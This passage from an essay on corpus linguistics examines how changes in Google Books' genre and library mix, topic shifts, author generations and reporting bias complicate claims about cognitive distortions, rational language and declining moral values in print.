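Even if a researcher holds genre shares constant, the books from different periods may come from different libraries. Schmidt described on his blog, Sapping Attention (2022), how books from Harvard and the New York Public Library disappear from HathiTrust's collection after 1922, leaving mostly books from Michigan and California. The HathiTrust Research Center ended its services on 30 September 2026, but its *2026 HTRC Transition Guide* says that access to the Bookworm tool will continue through the University of Illinois.

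### Subtracting the topic

Labels are unnecessary if the text itself can show which subjects are on the rise. Karjus, Blythe and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the dynamics of topical fluctuations in language*, built a method on this idea. They define a noun's topic in each decade as the 75 words most strongly associated with it, counting words within ten words on either side. They then average the changes in those words' log frequencies since the previous decade, giving more weight to the most strongly associated words. They call this average "advection", after the physics term for transport by a moving fluid. Subtracting it from the change in the noun's own log frequency leaves the part that the topic does not explain.

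In the Corpus of Historical American English, for example, the frequency of "payment" more than tripled, from 69 occurrences per million words in the 1900s to 226 in the 1930s. The words around it also became more common. Subtracting their increase leaves "payment" rising only to 113.

Karjus and colleagues tested whether the method detects a change of genre by treating academic articles from 2005 to 2010 as the first "period" and radio and television transcripts from the same years as the second. Nearly all the difference between the two therefore came from genre. Topic changes accounted for 73% of the variation in how much nouns rose or fell in frequency, compared with an average of 25 to 30% between real decades. The percentage for real decades tended to be higher when their genre mixes differed more.

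The method needs enough running text to include a word at least 100 times in each period, but Google's public tables only contain sequences of up to five words. Karjus and colleagues tested the method on nouns, and they expect topic to have a weaker effect on words with general meanings. "Get" and "give" are verbs with very general meanings.

The subtraction could remove too much. Karjus and colleagues replaced four stable words, including "roof" and "town", with invented synonyms, changing a few more occurrences in each decade, and the replacement was still fully visible after the adjustment. This is reassuring for linguists who study how one word displaces another, but less so for a study of values. If people came to care less about duty, they would presumably also write less about obedience, honour and conscience. Those words are likely to appear near "duty", so the method would treat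 their decline as a fading topic and subtract it from the decline of "duty". Karjus and colleagues recognise that these fluctuations are a nuisance in the study of language but the object of study in culturomics.

Linguists have a simpler way to control for topic, which is to compare how often writers use each of two words or spellings with the same meaning. *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (Amato, Lacasa and colleagues, 2018) tracks 2,541 such choices in English and Spanish books, including "garbage" against "rubbish" in American ones. An increase in books about waste disposal would raise the counts of both words but leave their ratio largely unchanged. Greenfield's pairs don't control for topic in this way, because words such as "choose" and "obliged" differ in meaning and may well be typical of different kinds of book.

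### Comparing generations of writers

The mix of authors also changes as some retire or die and younger ones replace them, so the language of books can change even if no individual author's vocabulary does. Schmidt (2011), in *Age cohort and Vocabulary use*, separated this turnover from changes in individual authors' usage by plotting a word's frequency against both the year of publication and the author's age.

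"Outside" became steadily more common in print between 1830 and 1922, but writers born around 1855 used it about as often in the 1920s as in the 1890s. The rise came mainly from younger writers, who used it more than their elders in any given year. "Evolution," by contrast, caught on among writers of all ages between 1870 and 1890, and in the 1890s its heaviest users were in their late sixties and seventies. Use of "war" jumped among writers of every age in 1917. Schmidt found that most words with a long, steady trend changed more between generations than within them. However, his data were patchy and he smoothed them heavily, and some generations did use "outside" more as they aged.

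A decade later, Underwood, Kiley and their colleagues tested the idea on 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. They compared how well the author's year of birth and the year of publication explained the prominence of each of 200 topics. Year of birth accounted for 54.7% of the variation that time could explain. They also found that writers changed over their careers, but much more slowly as they got older. The test included only authors who had lived in the United States for a significant part of their careers, so that a changing mix of nationalities could not produce the result.

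The effects of age, generation and current events are notoriously hard to separate. An author's age is the year of publication minus the year of birth, so, as Vaisey (2023) explains in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, there are three effects to estimate but only two independent variables. Any estimate therefore rests on an assumption. When Underwood and colleagues left age out, the figure rose to 56.5%, and a stricter test of predictions on unseen authors lowered it to 49.3%. The safe reading is about half of a small quantity, since time explains little of the difference between one novel and the next.

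This kind of analysis could test Greenfield's suggestion that the war and the civil rights movement caused the mid-century dip in "get". If she is right, writers of all ages should have started using "get" less at about the same time, just as they all started using "war" more in 1917. If the decline instead began with writers born after a certain date, its cause probably dates from their youth, decades earlier. The test requires authors' birth years, which Google's tables do not contain.

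### When a change of mix is a change in culture

Kitagawa's formula also works with generations in place of genres. Most of the rise in "outside" would then count as a mix effect, because writers largely kept their habits while younger writers replaced older ones. But the language of books still changed, and the rise wasn't an accident of which books were scanned. Public opinion can change in the same way, as one generation replaces another, without anyone changing their mind.

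The same may be true of genres. Suppose fiction's share grows because readers have become more interested in other people's feelings and so want more novels. Greenfield's conclusion about inner life would then be partly right, even though the whole rise in "feel" would be a mix effect that reweighting would erase. The formula cannot show whether this is why fiction's share grew. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease*, which applies the split to deaths among men and women, warns that the split "is arithmetic" and does not by itself identify a mechanism.

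Publishing records help to separate changes in what people published from changes in what a library or company collected. In the example where usage falls by a tenth, each percentage point that fiction gains adds 6.65 occurrences of "feel" per million words. Suppose fiction grows from 10% to 30% of the corpus, but national records show it growing only from 10% to 15% of all newly published text. The five points that come from publishing add about 33 occurrences per million, and the 15 that come from collecting add about 100. A researcher studying usage should set aside the full 133, while one studying culture can discard the 100 and try to explain the 33. Cheaper printing could have caused that increase as easily as a new interest in feelings, and telling these apart would take evidence such as book prices, sales and library loans.

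## The dispute over distorted thinking in books

In *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades*, Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021) counted phrases associated with depression in more than 14 million books and found that they had surged in recent decades. A historian, a psychologist and a linguist replied the same year that the rise reflected a change in the mix of books rather than in usage, because Google had added more novels. Both sides used Google's public counts, which came without a list of titles, so they had to estimate fiction's contribution indirectly.

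### Counting 241 phrases

Cognitive behavioural therapy, a standard treatment for depression, assumes that depressed people tend to make certain errors in thinking, known as cognitive distortions. For instance, they may expect disaster or see everything as wholly good or bad. A panel of therapy specialists chose 241 short English phrases to mark 12 types of distortion. According to *Global Catastrophizing* (2021), a blog post about the study, "you always" marks overgeneralizing, "everyone knows" marks assuming what other people think, and "will never end" marks exaggerating how bad things are.

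The phrases count regardless of context, so "I am a" is treated as a sign of the habit of labelling oneself whether the next word is "loser" or "lady". The main evidence that the phrases measure anything is an earlier social media study, in which some of the same researchers found that people with depression used them more than a random sample of people did.

Bollen and colleagues took yearly counts from Google's third release, which runs to 2019, and divided them by the number of sentences, estimated from full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. Because some phrases are far more common than others, they converted each phrase's yearly rates to z-scores. A z-score is the distance from the phrase's average for 1895 to 2019, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from that average). The main result for each language is the median z-score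 of its phrases.

| Books | Number of books | Phrases | Rise begins | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American English | 9,018,119 | 241 | 1978 | almost 2 standard deviations above earlier levels |
| Spanish | 1,658,438 | 435 | 1984 | more than 1 above the historical baseline |
| German | 3,843,962 | 296 | 2007 | nearly 2 above the historical average |

The American curve falls for most of the twentieth century, with a sharp peak in 1968, and reaches its lowest point in 1978. The German curve peaks in the early 1920s and again in 1946. Bollen and colleagues took these peaks as evidence that the phrases become more common in times of real distress, and suggested that Nazi propaganda may have added to the 1946 peak. That suggestion is weaker than it looks, because Koplenig had found that the German books from the Nazi years in an earlier release of the corpus were strongly skewed towards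 those published in Switzerland.

All the types of distortion except "should" statements show the recent surge. The types overlap, so these are not 11 separate confirmations. *Prevalence of Cognitive Distortion Markers in a Suicide Prevention Chat Service* (2026), which applied the same phrases to messages from people seeking help, notes that the types may all belong to a single class of rigid and exaggerated thinking. A larger share of novels could also have raised them all.

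The team mentioned inequality, the recession that began in 2007 and social media only as speculation about causes, and wrote that it "remains uncertain" whether the phrases reflect a society's wellbeing at all.

### The comparison with random phrases

Specialists choosing phrases today may pick expressions that sound natural now, and such phrases would seem to become more common over time even if nobody's thinking had changed. To check for this, Bollen and colleagues built a null model, which shows the trend to expect from phrases chosen at random. They drew 10,000 sets of 241 random phrases from Google's tables. Each set matched the real list in its number of one-word, two-word and longer phrases, and each phrase had to occur in at least 100 of the 125 years. Because the corpus holds much more recent text than old text, random draws also favour recent language. In recent decades the real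 markers rose well above the range that contained 95% of the random sets.

The team had also considered the growth of scientific writing that Pechenick and colleagues found. They reasoned that more technical prose should make personal phrases rarer, whereas the phrases had become more common. But the American curve falls until 1978, as expected while scientific books were taking up more of the corpus. It then rises, most steeply after 1999, when fiction's share was growing. Known shifts in the mix of books could therefore produce the shape of the whole curve. Whether they could produce changes this large depends on how much more common the phrases are in fiction and how much fiction Google added.

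### The case for a change of mix

Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021), in *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*, argued that the growth of fiction explained the surge. Schmidt first made the case on Twitter, where, Broadstreet reports, he noted that words such as "toes" and "hair" are also more common in fiction. If novels make up more of a corpus, "toes" will become more frequent too, but that increase would not be evidence of depression.

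The first of their two figures applies this reasoning to many words at once. It compares how much more common each word is in fiction than in the corpus generally with how much the word's overall frequency has risen, and fits a straight line to the results. Words that were relatively more common in fiction rose more. If fiction grows from 5% to 35% of a corpus and no writer's habits change, a word twice as common in fiction as elsewhere becomes 29% more frequent overall, and a word half as common in fiction as elsewhere becomes 15% less frequent.

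A correlation of this kind is good evidence that the changing mix of genres affected the frequency of much of the vocabulary. It does not show how much of the markers' rise came from the mix, since words typical of fiction could also have become more common within every genre. A fairer measure of any remaining surge would be how much more the markers rose than other words equally typical of fiction.

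The second figure compares the markers with the separate words in them. If the words of a phrase combined at random, the phrase's frequency would be the product of their frequencies, and the logarithm of that frequency would be the sum of their logarithms. For example, if "I", "am" and "a" each became 10% more common, one would expect "I am a" to become 33% more common even if people were no more inclined to label themselves. Schmidt and colleagues found that the markers' curve closely follows this sum.

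Bollen and his co-authors replied that they would have predicted this, because nobody can write "completely bad" without "completely" and "bad", and both words are signs of distorted thinking. This argument works for "completely bad" but is weaker for much of the list, because the panel deliberately built its phrases, including "will be" and "he thinks", from very common words. "I", "am" and "a" are not signs of distorted thinking, and their rise might show only that books contain more dialogue or more first-person stories.

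### How much could fiction explain?

In *Reply to Schmidt et al* (2021), Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues accepted that the markers are more common in fiction than in English books overall, and put the difference at about 43%. They calculated that the growth of fiction would raise the markers' frequency by only 16% between 1980 and 2019, which they considered much smaller than the surge they had observed.

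The two percentages imply a particular growth in fiction, which one can check. Set the markers' overall rate at the start to 1, so that their rate in fiction is 1.43. If fiction begins with a share s, the rate in other books must be (1 − 1.43s)/(1 − s) for the average to come out at 1, and the gap between fiction and the rest is then 0.43/(1 − s). If fiction's share grows by d and the rates stay fixed, the overall rate rises by

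0.43 × d/(1 − s)

For this to equal 0.16, d/(1 − s) must be 0.16/0.43, or about 0.37, so fiction must have taken over about 37% of the share that other books had held.

*The rise and fall of rationality in language* (Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues, 2021), which Bollen also co-wrote, gives an independent estimate that fiction made up about 5% of the English corpus until 1975 and about 35% in recent years. Fiction therefore replaced 32% of the share that other books had held (30 of 95 percentage points), which should raise the markers by about 14%. That is close enough to 16% to make the reply's figure believable.

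However, the calculation assumes that the 43% compares fiction with the corpus of around 1980, and the reply does not give the years. If the team instead compared fiction with recent English books, fiction already made up about a third of the comparison corpus. A 43% lead over that corpus would mean a lead of about 86% over other books, and the same growth in fiction would then raise the markers by about 25%.

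These percentages are also hard to compare with the surge, because the published curves are in standard deviations and the reply does not convert between the two. If a marker's frequency typically varies by 8% of its average, a 16% rise is two standard deviations, about the size of the whole American surge. If it typically varies by 20%, the same rise is less than one standard deviation. Publishing the markers' yearly frequencies alongside the z-scores would make the comparison possible.

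In its reply, the team also maintained that the random phrases already "specifically" control for changes in composition. They would do so if they were as concentrated in fiction as the markers, but the team matched them for length and recency, not for genre. When the share of novels grows, a phrase that is equally common in all genres doesn't become more frequent, and a phrase from law or chemistry becomes rarer. A phrase drawn at random from Google's tables could easily be of either kind. The markers are also more frequent than about 95% of the phrases in the data, so a typical random phrase is much rarer than a typical marker.

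A post on the forum GreaterWrong with the same title as the original paper, *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades*, also questioned the null model. It pointed out that the random phrases were more common early in the twentieth century than later. This is odd for a sample meant to favour recent language. A much better control would be to draw new random sets of phrases that match the markers in length, frequency and how much they lean towards fiction. Google's tables for English and for English fiction contain the counts needed to do this.

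### Taking the fiction out

For the best evidence in their reply, Bollen and colleagues subtracted the counts in Google's Fiction set from those in the English corpus and redrew the curve, which hardly changed. If novels labelled as fiction had caused the surge, removing them should have flattened it, so this result is a real problem for Schmidt and colleagues.

The seriousness of this problem depends on how much fiction Google failed to label. Scheffer and colleagues, who used the same subtraction, concede that the remainder "cannot be considered free of fiction". Suppose, as an invented example, that Google left one novel unlabelled for every two it labelled. As labelled fiction grew from 5% to 35% of the corpus, unlabelled fiction would have grown from 2.5% to 17.5%. After the subtraction, unlabelled fiction would make up about 3% of the remainder at the start and 27% at the end. That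 is a rise of about 24 percentage points, roughly half the rise in fiction's share of the whole corpus.

The subtraction could also hide part of a real rise. Underwood and colleagues found that catalogues often failed to label older fiction. If labelling has improved, the early remainder contains more unlabelled novels than the late one.

Later researchers have treated the Fiction set as fairly clean. *Ousiometrics* (2026), a study of word meanings that shares authors with the critique by Pechenick and colleagues, calls the 2019 version "relatively science-free". This means only that there is little science among the books labelled as fiction. The subtraction works only if there is also little fiction among the books without that label, which nobody can check without titles.

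A smaller mismatch is also present, because the original English curve covered American books, while Google's Fiction set includes both American and British ones, as Younes and Reips (2019) note in *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies*. Subtracting the Fiction set from the American counts would remove British books that were never in them, and subtracting it from all English books produces a curve for a different collection from the original.

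Even perfect labels for fiction would correct for only one change in the corpus, the share of fiction. Memoirs, self-help books and popular religious books are nonfiction, but they are also full of "you", "I" and "never". A self-help book based on cognitive therapy may print dozens of distorted thoughts so that readers can learn to correct them. If publishers brought out more such books, or Google added more of them to the corpus, the markers would become more common in the remaining nonfiction even if no author had become more depressed.

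No one has run even this test on the Spanish and German surges, because Google offers a fiction set only in English. The German surge looks especially doubtful. Its curve is flat from the 1950s to 2007 and then jumps almost at once. Bollen and colleagues linked the jump to the start of the recession, but most books take a year or more to write and publish. Scheffer and colleagues date the switch from library books to publishers' files to between 2004 and 2007, and a new source of books can change the counts immediately. The American and Spanish rises started around 1980, so the switch cannot explain how they began.

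### A similar claim about rational language

Six weeks after the reply, Scheffer and colleagues published their own study of Google's counts. They reported that words associated with reasoning, such as "determine" and "conclusion", became more common from 1850 to about 1980 and then declined, while words such as "feel" and "believe" did the opposite. They linked the reversal to a "post-truth era". Marten Scheffer, an ecologist, told Kleis (2022) that he had begun by trying out words in the Ngram Viewer, a step he described as "just cherry-picking".

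To avoid hand-picking words, his team took the 5,000 most common words in English and Spanish and used principal component analysis, a method that finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a large set of curves. The strongest pattern was a steady trend from old-fashioned words to modern ones. The second was a slow fall followed by a steep recent rise. The English words that matched this second pattern most closely include "angry", "voice", "sofa", "drunk", "potion" and "whispering", which was among those that tracked the emotional tone of the books. At the opposite end are "secretary", "report", "committee", "annual" and the names of most months.

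Scheffer and colleagues read this as a contrast between a personal and a societal view of the world. It could equally reflect a difference in genre, such as that between novels and annual reports. Their hand-picked words for rationality have a similar weakness because they include "data", "model" and "percent", which Pechenick and colleagues had used to track the growth of scientific books.

The team did more than Bollen and colleagues had done to rule this out. They plotted the two groups of words within fiction alone, and in English with the labelled fiction removed, and the trends were closely parallel. A trend that appears within fiction can't be the result of fiction's growing share. They also found the same broad pattern in Google's 2009 release, which has a different mix of genres, and in the *New York Times*. Words that became more common in books between 2004 and 2019 also tended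 to become more common in Google searches, which don't depend on what Google scanned. However, the surge was weaker outside fiction than in the whole corpus, which the team attributed to the growing proportion of novels.

The pattern can be much weaker in newspapers than in books. In *Using big data to track major shifts in human cognition* (2022), DeDeo observes that rational words in Google Books outnumbered intuitive ones by about three to one in 1980 but were roughly level with them 40 years later. In the *New York Times* the shift was about 50%. He also ran the word lists through the *Guardian*, the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and the *Santa Fe New Mexican*, after dropping "unit", "model" and "size", which mostly turned up in advertisements, and "hunch", which the scanning software kept finding by mistake.

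The long rise of rational language appeared in every newspaper, but the fall was much less consistent. In the *Guardian* the peak came in the 1950s, 30 years earlier than in the Google data, and in the two local newspapers the decline after the 1980s was weaker. None of the newspapers showed the acceleration after 2000 that an explanation based on social media requires. Newspapers can also change their mix of content, for instance by adding lifestyle pages, but they did not go through Google's change of supply. Because the acceleration appears only in the source whose supply changed, it is the part of the pattern most likely to be an artifact.

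DeDeo also took up a point that Bollen and colleagues had dismissed. Schmidt and colleagues had remarked that "Derrida", the name of a French philosopher, appears in books more often than "The Beatles". Bollen and colleagues called this a red herring because they followed phrases over time rather than comparing phrases with each other. But the gap between what publishers print and what people read can also change over time, for instance when a new academic field starts producing books. DeDeo notes that nobody has systematically studied how much this affects Google Books.

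Other critics accepted that usage had changed but questioned what the change meant. In a letter, *Colloquialization as a key factor in historical changes of rational and emotional words* (2022), Sun proposed as an explanation that written language had drifted towards everyday speech. Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues (2022) answered in *Reply to Sun*. Scheffer's team had themselves cited as support a finding that legislation has become more informal, but writing a law in plainer English does not make it less rational. One commenter at Language Log, under *Language meets literature; rationality vs. experience; fiction vis-à-vis nonfiction*, noticed that "true" and "truth" were counted as signs of intuition, and doubted that writing more about truth is evidence of caring less about it.

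The markers of distorted thinking are open to the same objection. The GreaterWrong post found that "I", "me" and "my" also declined through the twentieth century and then rose sharply. Bollen and colleagues had argued that pronouns do not matter, because depressed people use more of the markers both with and without pronouns. But that finding is about differences between people on social media at one time, and it does not show that a fashion for first-person narration would leave the counts in books unchanged.

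### What would decide it

Both sides agree that Google's English corpus gained fiction and that the markers are more common in fiction, so at least part of the English surge comes from the changing mix of books. The null model cannot remove that part. But the subtraction makes it unlikely that labelled fiction explains the whole surge. It remains open whether people writing the same kind of book came to use these phrases more.

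An obvious next step is to plot the markers within the Fiction set alone, as Scheffer and colleagues did with their words and as Younes and Reips recommend. A pattern found in the full corpus may not hold up there. *Increasing digitalization is associated with anxiety and depression* (2023) correlated the frequencies of anxiety, depression and digital words in Google Books, then repeated the analysis in fiction. The links between anxiety and depression words (0.64) and between depression and digital words (0.71) held up, but the link between anxiety and digital words did not (0.16).

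Checking a second corpus with a known composition would be better still. *What should we call mental ill health?* (2024), a study of terms such as "mental illness", required trends in Google Books to appear also in the Corpus of Historical American English and its contemporary companion. Fiction makes up around half of the historical corpus in every decade, so a growing share of novels could not cause a surge there. If the markers stayed level within that corpus's novels, magazines and newspapers, the surge in Google Books would be an artifact of its composition, whereas a rise in all three would mean that usage had changed.

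Even then, writing might only have become more conversational. Comparing each marker with a milder phrase of the same form would help to show whether writers had also come to think in more absolute terms. More dialogue should raise "you always" and "you sometimes" together, and more first-person narration should raise both "I never" and "I rarely". If thinking had become more absolute, "always" and "never" should have become more common relative to the milder words within each genre.

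## When mentioning a value shows holding it

Suppose a researcher holds every genre's share of the corpus constant and still finds that "honesty" became rarer in novels, sermons and newspapers alike. Writers have then changed their usage, but to conclude that the population came to care less about honesty, the researcher must also assume that people who mention a value more hold it more strongly, and that people who write are representative of those who don't.

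### Mentioning, endorsing, acting on and assuming a value

A word count measures only how often people mention a value. They may mention it without endorsing it, or endorse it without acting on it, and some people act on a value all their lives without mentioning it.

A preacher who tells the congregation that honesty pleases God is endorsing honesty, though preachers tend to choose virtues they think their listeners lack. In a satire, a swindler may say the same sentence, and the joke depends on readers knowing that he doesn't mean it. Lawyers at a fraud trial may say "honesty" many times because they disagree about whether the defendant was honest. In a year with twice as many fraud trials, the word would appear about twice as often in court transcripts, even though people were probably less honest that year.

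Counting value words cannot detect even a flat denial. Chen and Ye (2025), in *From Affect to Values*, point out that the Chinese sentences for "I think integrity is important" and "I don't think integrity is important" get the same score, because each contains "integrity" once. Their own method subtracts the value words in any sentence with an odd number of negations. This corrects for the denial, but it still counts a swindler's talk of integrity. Other texts mention values because that kind of document is expected to, which seems to be what Ulibarri and colleagues meant by "performative planning" in the title of their study of wildfire plans.

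A norm that everyone accepts may hardly appear in print. Novelists seldom mention that a dinner guest didn't steal from the host. The norm against such theft appears mostly when somebody breaks it or people argue about it. A value might therefore be rare in print when nobody holds it, common while people dispute it, and rare again once everyone accepts it. The word "slavery" fits this pattern, with peaks during the Civil War and the civil rights movement. Its decline in frequency after the 1860s is not evidence that Americans had come to object to slavery less.

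### Reporting bias

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, described it as a problem for computer scientists who wanted to extract common sense from text. In counts from about a trillion words of web pages, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times, more than four times as often as "hugged" and almost four times as often as "breathed". "Was late" is 15 times as common as "was on time". The pages mention plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

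Part of their explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers try to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People therefore leave out what everyone knows. They also prefer to write about what interests them. Gordon and Van Durme derived several hypotheses from this, two of which are important for studying values. People are less likely to report something the more they expect it, and more likely to report it the more they value it, even when it is unsurprising. For example, an account of a forest fire will list the houses that burned but won't mention the chipmunks.

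For values, these two tendencies work against each other. If people come to care more about honesty, they should write about it more, but if they also become more honest, there is less to write about. Suppose writers mention honesty only when someone has lied. The number of mentions is then the number of lies multiplied by the share of lies that people think worth writing about. If the number of lies halves and that share rises by half, mentions fall to 0.5 × 1.5, or 75% of their earlier level, even though people lie less and care more about honesty.

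Gordon and Van Durme add that reporting bias varies by genre, since sports pages over-report matches and tabloids over-report scandals. Counting within one genre keeps the bias constant only while the genre's standards for what is worth reporting stay the same.

They also suggest where unstated knowledge can be found. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two, and "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" implies that crashes usually hurt people. Norms can be implied in the same way. "He left without even thanking her" contains no virtue word, but its writer clearly expects readers to think he should have thanked her. A historian could track phrases such as "without even thanking" or "didn't even apologize" over time, and they are short enough to appear in Google's tables if they occur often enough. Counting them would come closer to showing what people took for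 granted than counting "gratitude" does.

Language models don't simply reproduce the frequencies in their training text. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that early models judged the plausibility of common but unmentioned things better than raw counts did, but overestimated very rare ones. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked larger models, including GPT-3, for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. Checking whether a model has correctly inferred a norm that writers left unsaid is much harder than checking a colour, which anyone can do by looking at the object.

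### Virtue words in books and morality in surveys

Kesebir and Kesebir (2012), in *The cultural salience of moral character and virtue declined*, expected growing individualism to make moral language rarer in American books. They found that the use of general moral terms such as "virtue", "decency" and "conscience" declined through the twentieth century. Of 50 words for particular virtues, including "honesty", "patience" and "compassion", 74% declined significantly.

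The decline depends on how one adds up the words. Michael Prinzing, a researcher on character education, reanalysed the same 50 words with a model that estimates the average change in their frequencies, and found no significant change between 1900 and 1999. Both results can be correct, because Kesebir and Kesebir in effect counted each word equally, and 37 of the 50 declined. In an average of frequencies, a common word such as "love" can outweigh a dozen rare ones such as "humbleness".

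Prinzing also studied a longer period, and he estimates that the average virtue word lost about 23 occurrences per million words over the nineteenth century and regained about 5 between 2000 and 2022. The recent rise coincides with the change in Google's sources, so it may not reflect a change in usage. Other word lists show different trends. Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019), in *Twentieth century morality*, tracked 304 moral terms in six groups from 1900 to 2007. Each group followed a different trend, often changing direction several times. Cosmos' *‘Moral polarisation’ in Anglophone world* quotes them as saying that after about 1980 "moral content increasingly saturates the database".

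Surveys seem to contradict the account of moral decline. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 107 questions about current morality that pollsters had asked Americans at least twice, ten or more years apart, between 1965 and 2020. About 4.5 million people answered them. Respondents were asked, for example, whether people mostly try to be helpful, or whether they had recently let a stranger go ahead of them in line. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variance in the answers. Yet when pollsters asked directly whether morality was changing, in 177 questions between 1949 and 2019, most respondents said it was getting worse on 84% of the questions. Mastroianni and Gilbert concluded that the decline is an illusion.

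The figure of 0.3% is compatible with a change of several percentage points in people's answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* looks at one of the questions, whether most people can be trusted. The share who said yes fell from about 45% to 30% over some 50 years, but the year explained only 0.8% of the variance. That percentage is small because individual yes-or-no answers vary so much. Around an average of 37.5%, their variance is 0.375 × 0.625, or 0.234. An even decline of 15 percentage points adds a variance of 0.15²/12, or 0.0019, which is 0.8% of 0.234. By the same formula, 0.3% corresponds to a change of about 9 points, so answers to a typical question could have shifted by several points in either direction and still counted as stable.

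The word counts and the surveys also barely overlap in time. Kesebir and Kesebir covered 1901 to 2000, and according to Astral Codex Ten, most of the survey questions about conduct cover only about 2000 to 2015. Prinzing found that virtue words became more common in those later years, while the conduct reported in surveys held roughly steady, so the two kinds of evidence still differ, but in the opposite direction.

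The two studies would measure different things even if they covered the same years. Kesebir and Kesebir measured how prominent a vocabulary was in books, which is all "cultural salience" means in their title. Mastroianni and Gilbert measured how people said they and others behaved. A society could treat strangers as kindly as ever while writing less about kindness. Neither study measures how much people care about being kind. That would require asking people how important it is, in the same words, over many decades.

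They also cover different parts of morality. The 50 virtue words include "purity", "temperance", "faith" and "fidelity". Mastroianni and Gilbert deliberately left out subjects that divided the population or whose moral standing had changed, such as going to church. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, none of their questions were about sex, marriage, drugs, religion or hard work. The post suggests that each generation sees decline because it judges by the standards it grew up with. If so, "purity" may have become rarer because many people stopped regarding it as a virtue. That would be a real change in values, and questions about letting strangers go first could not detect it. The word counts may be better evidence about virtues that went out of favour than about honesty, which hardly anyone has come to oppose.

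Reporting bias may help explain the illusion of moral decline. Mastroianni and Gilbert note that the mass media focus on bad behavior, so the public hears more bad than good about strangers. In one of their experiments, participants thought people in general had become less kind and honest between 2005 and 2020, but that the people they had known throughout that period had improved. Readers who judge strangers' morals from the news make the same mistake as a program that infers from word counts that murder is more common than hugging.

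### Testing text against people

The most direct test of the third premise is to compare people's writing with other evidence of their values. In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) did this with 767 people recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant wrote for at least six minutes about the values that guide their life, and for another six about everything they had done in the past week. They also rated 57 items on the Schwartz Value Survey, a standard questionnaire that measures ten values, such as achievement, tradition and benevolence.

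A program grouped words that often appeared together, producing 16 themes from the values essays and 27 from the behaviour essays. People who used more religious words scored higher on tradition and lower on self-direction in the questionnaire, as one would expect. But most links between the themes and the questionnaire scores were weak, and the theme of work, with words such as "job" and "goal", had no appreciable link to any of the ten values, including achievement.

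Boyd and colleagues blamed the questionnaire. Themes from the values essays were related to 14 of the 27 behaviour themes, while the questionnaire scores were related to only 6. This is some of the best evidence for text, but the comparison favours text because the behaviour themes also came from essays. Someone who likes writing about family will do so under either prompt. The team also asked closed questions about behaviour and reported that the answers corresponded very strongly with the essays, which weakens the objection but does not remove it.

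They then counted the same value words in Facebook posts. Among the 1,260 users who had taken the questionnaire, the links were even weaker. Honesty words had been linked to benevolence in the essays, but in the posts they had no appreciable link to any of the ten values. The same words are apparently more informative when people are answering a question about their values than when they are writing about something else, as they are in most books.

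Later researchers wrote word lists for each Schwartz value in advance. Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues built one for English, the Personal Values Dictionary, and found correlations of 0.1 to 0.4 with people's own reports for seven of the ten values. Chen and Ye translated and expanded it, then tested it on short essays by 230 Chinese speakers. The correlations with questionnaire scores ran from −0.11 for security to 0.19 for stimulation, and even the highest means that the text accounts for less than 4% of the variation in those scores. The text scores for caring about others and preserving tradition had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, compared with 0.28 in the questionnaire. Chen and Ye suggest that Chinese phrases about honouring one's parents express both values.

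A language model can use context that a word list ignores. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat with a bot for a month, then asked a model to fill in a values questionnaire for each person from the chats. Once the team had grouped the items into values, the model's answers agreed moderately with the participants' own, but the model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. Although it read whole conversations, some participants complained that it made too much of whatever they had happened to talk about, which is the same problem of treating mention as evidence of holding a value.

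When words are counted over millions of books, the random quirks of individual writers cancel out, but systematic ones don't. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) showed this for well-being, which is not a value but raises the same problem. It used over a billion tweets and 1.73 million answers to a Gallup survey to compare 1,208 American counties. By two popular word lists, counties whose tweets contained more positive words had lower life satisfaction, with correlations of −0.21 and −0.27. Among individual Facebook users, one of these lists had a correlation with well-being of 0.04, so combining many people's words had turned a negligible correlation into a misleading negative one.

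A few common words caused much of the problem. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of the positive words on one list, and people used them more in poorer and less happy counties. Removing those three changed the list's correlation with happiness from −0.13 to 0.13. Some supposedly negative words, such as "frustrating" and "embarrassing", were more common in happier counties, probably because older and better educated people use them.

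Jaidka and colleagues also reweighted both samples to match the census in age, gender, income and education, which changed the correlations by no more than 0.10. Reweighting did not correct for what the words meant, so counting virtue words could still mislead even in a book corpus with a perfectly controlled mix.

Text matched the survey much better when the researchers used the survey to determine what the words meant. They trained a statistical model to predict a county's Gallup answers from its whole vocabulary, and the predictions correlated with the survey at 0.51 to 0.64. The model associated mentions of taxes and mortgages with prosperity, for instance. Much of its success, however, came from detecting income and education. Because of results like these, *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness* (2026) calls language-based measures "a promising alternative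 to traditional surveys".

The method needs survey data to learn from, however, and none exists for the values of Americans in 1850. A model trained on tweets from 2012 and 2013 still worked almost as well in 2015 and 2016, but three years is a short time for word associations to change. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compared language models' picture of national values with repeated waves of the World Values Survey and found it accurate across countries but unreliable over time. A fair test for books would be to train a model on surveys and texts from the 1980s and 1990s, then check whether it can recover the survey answers of the 1960s.

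### Whose values?

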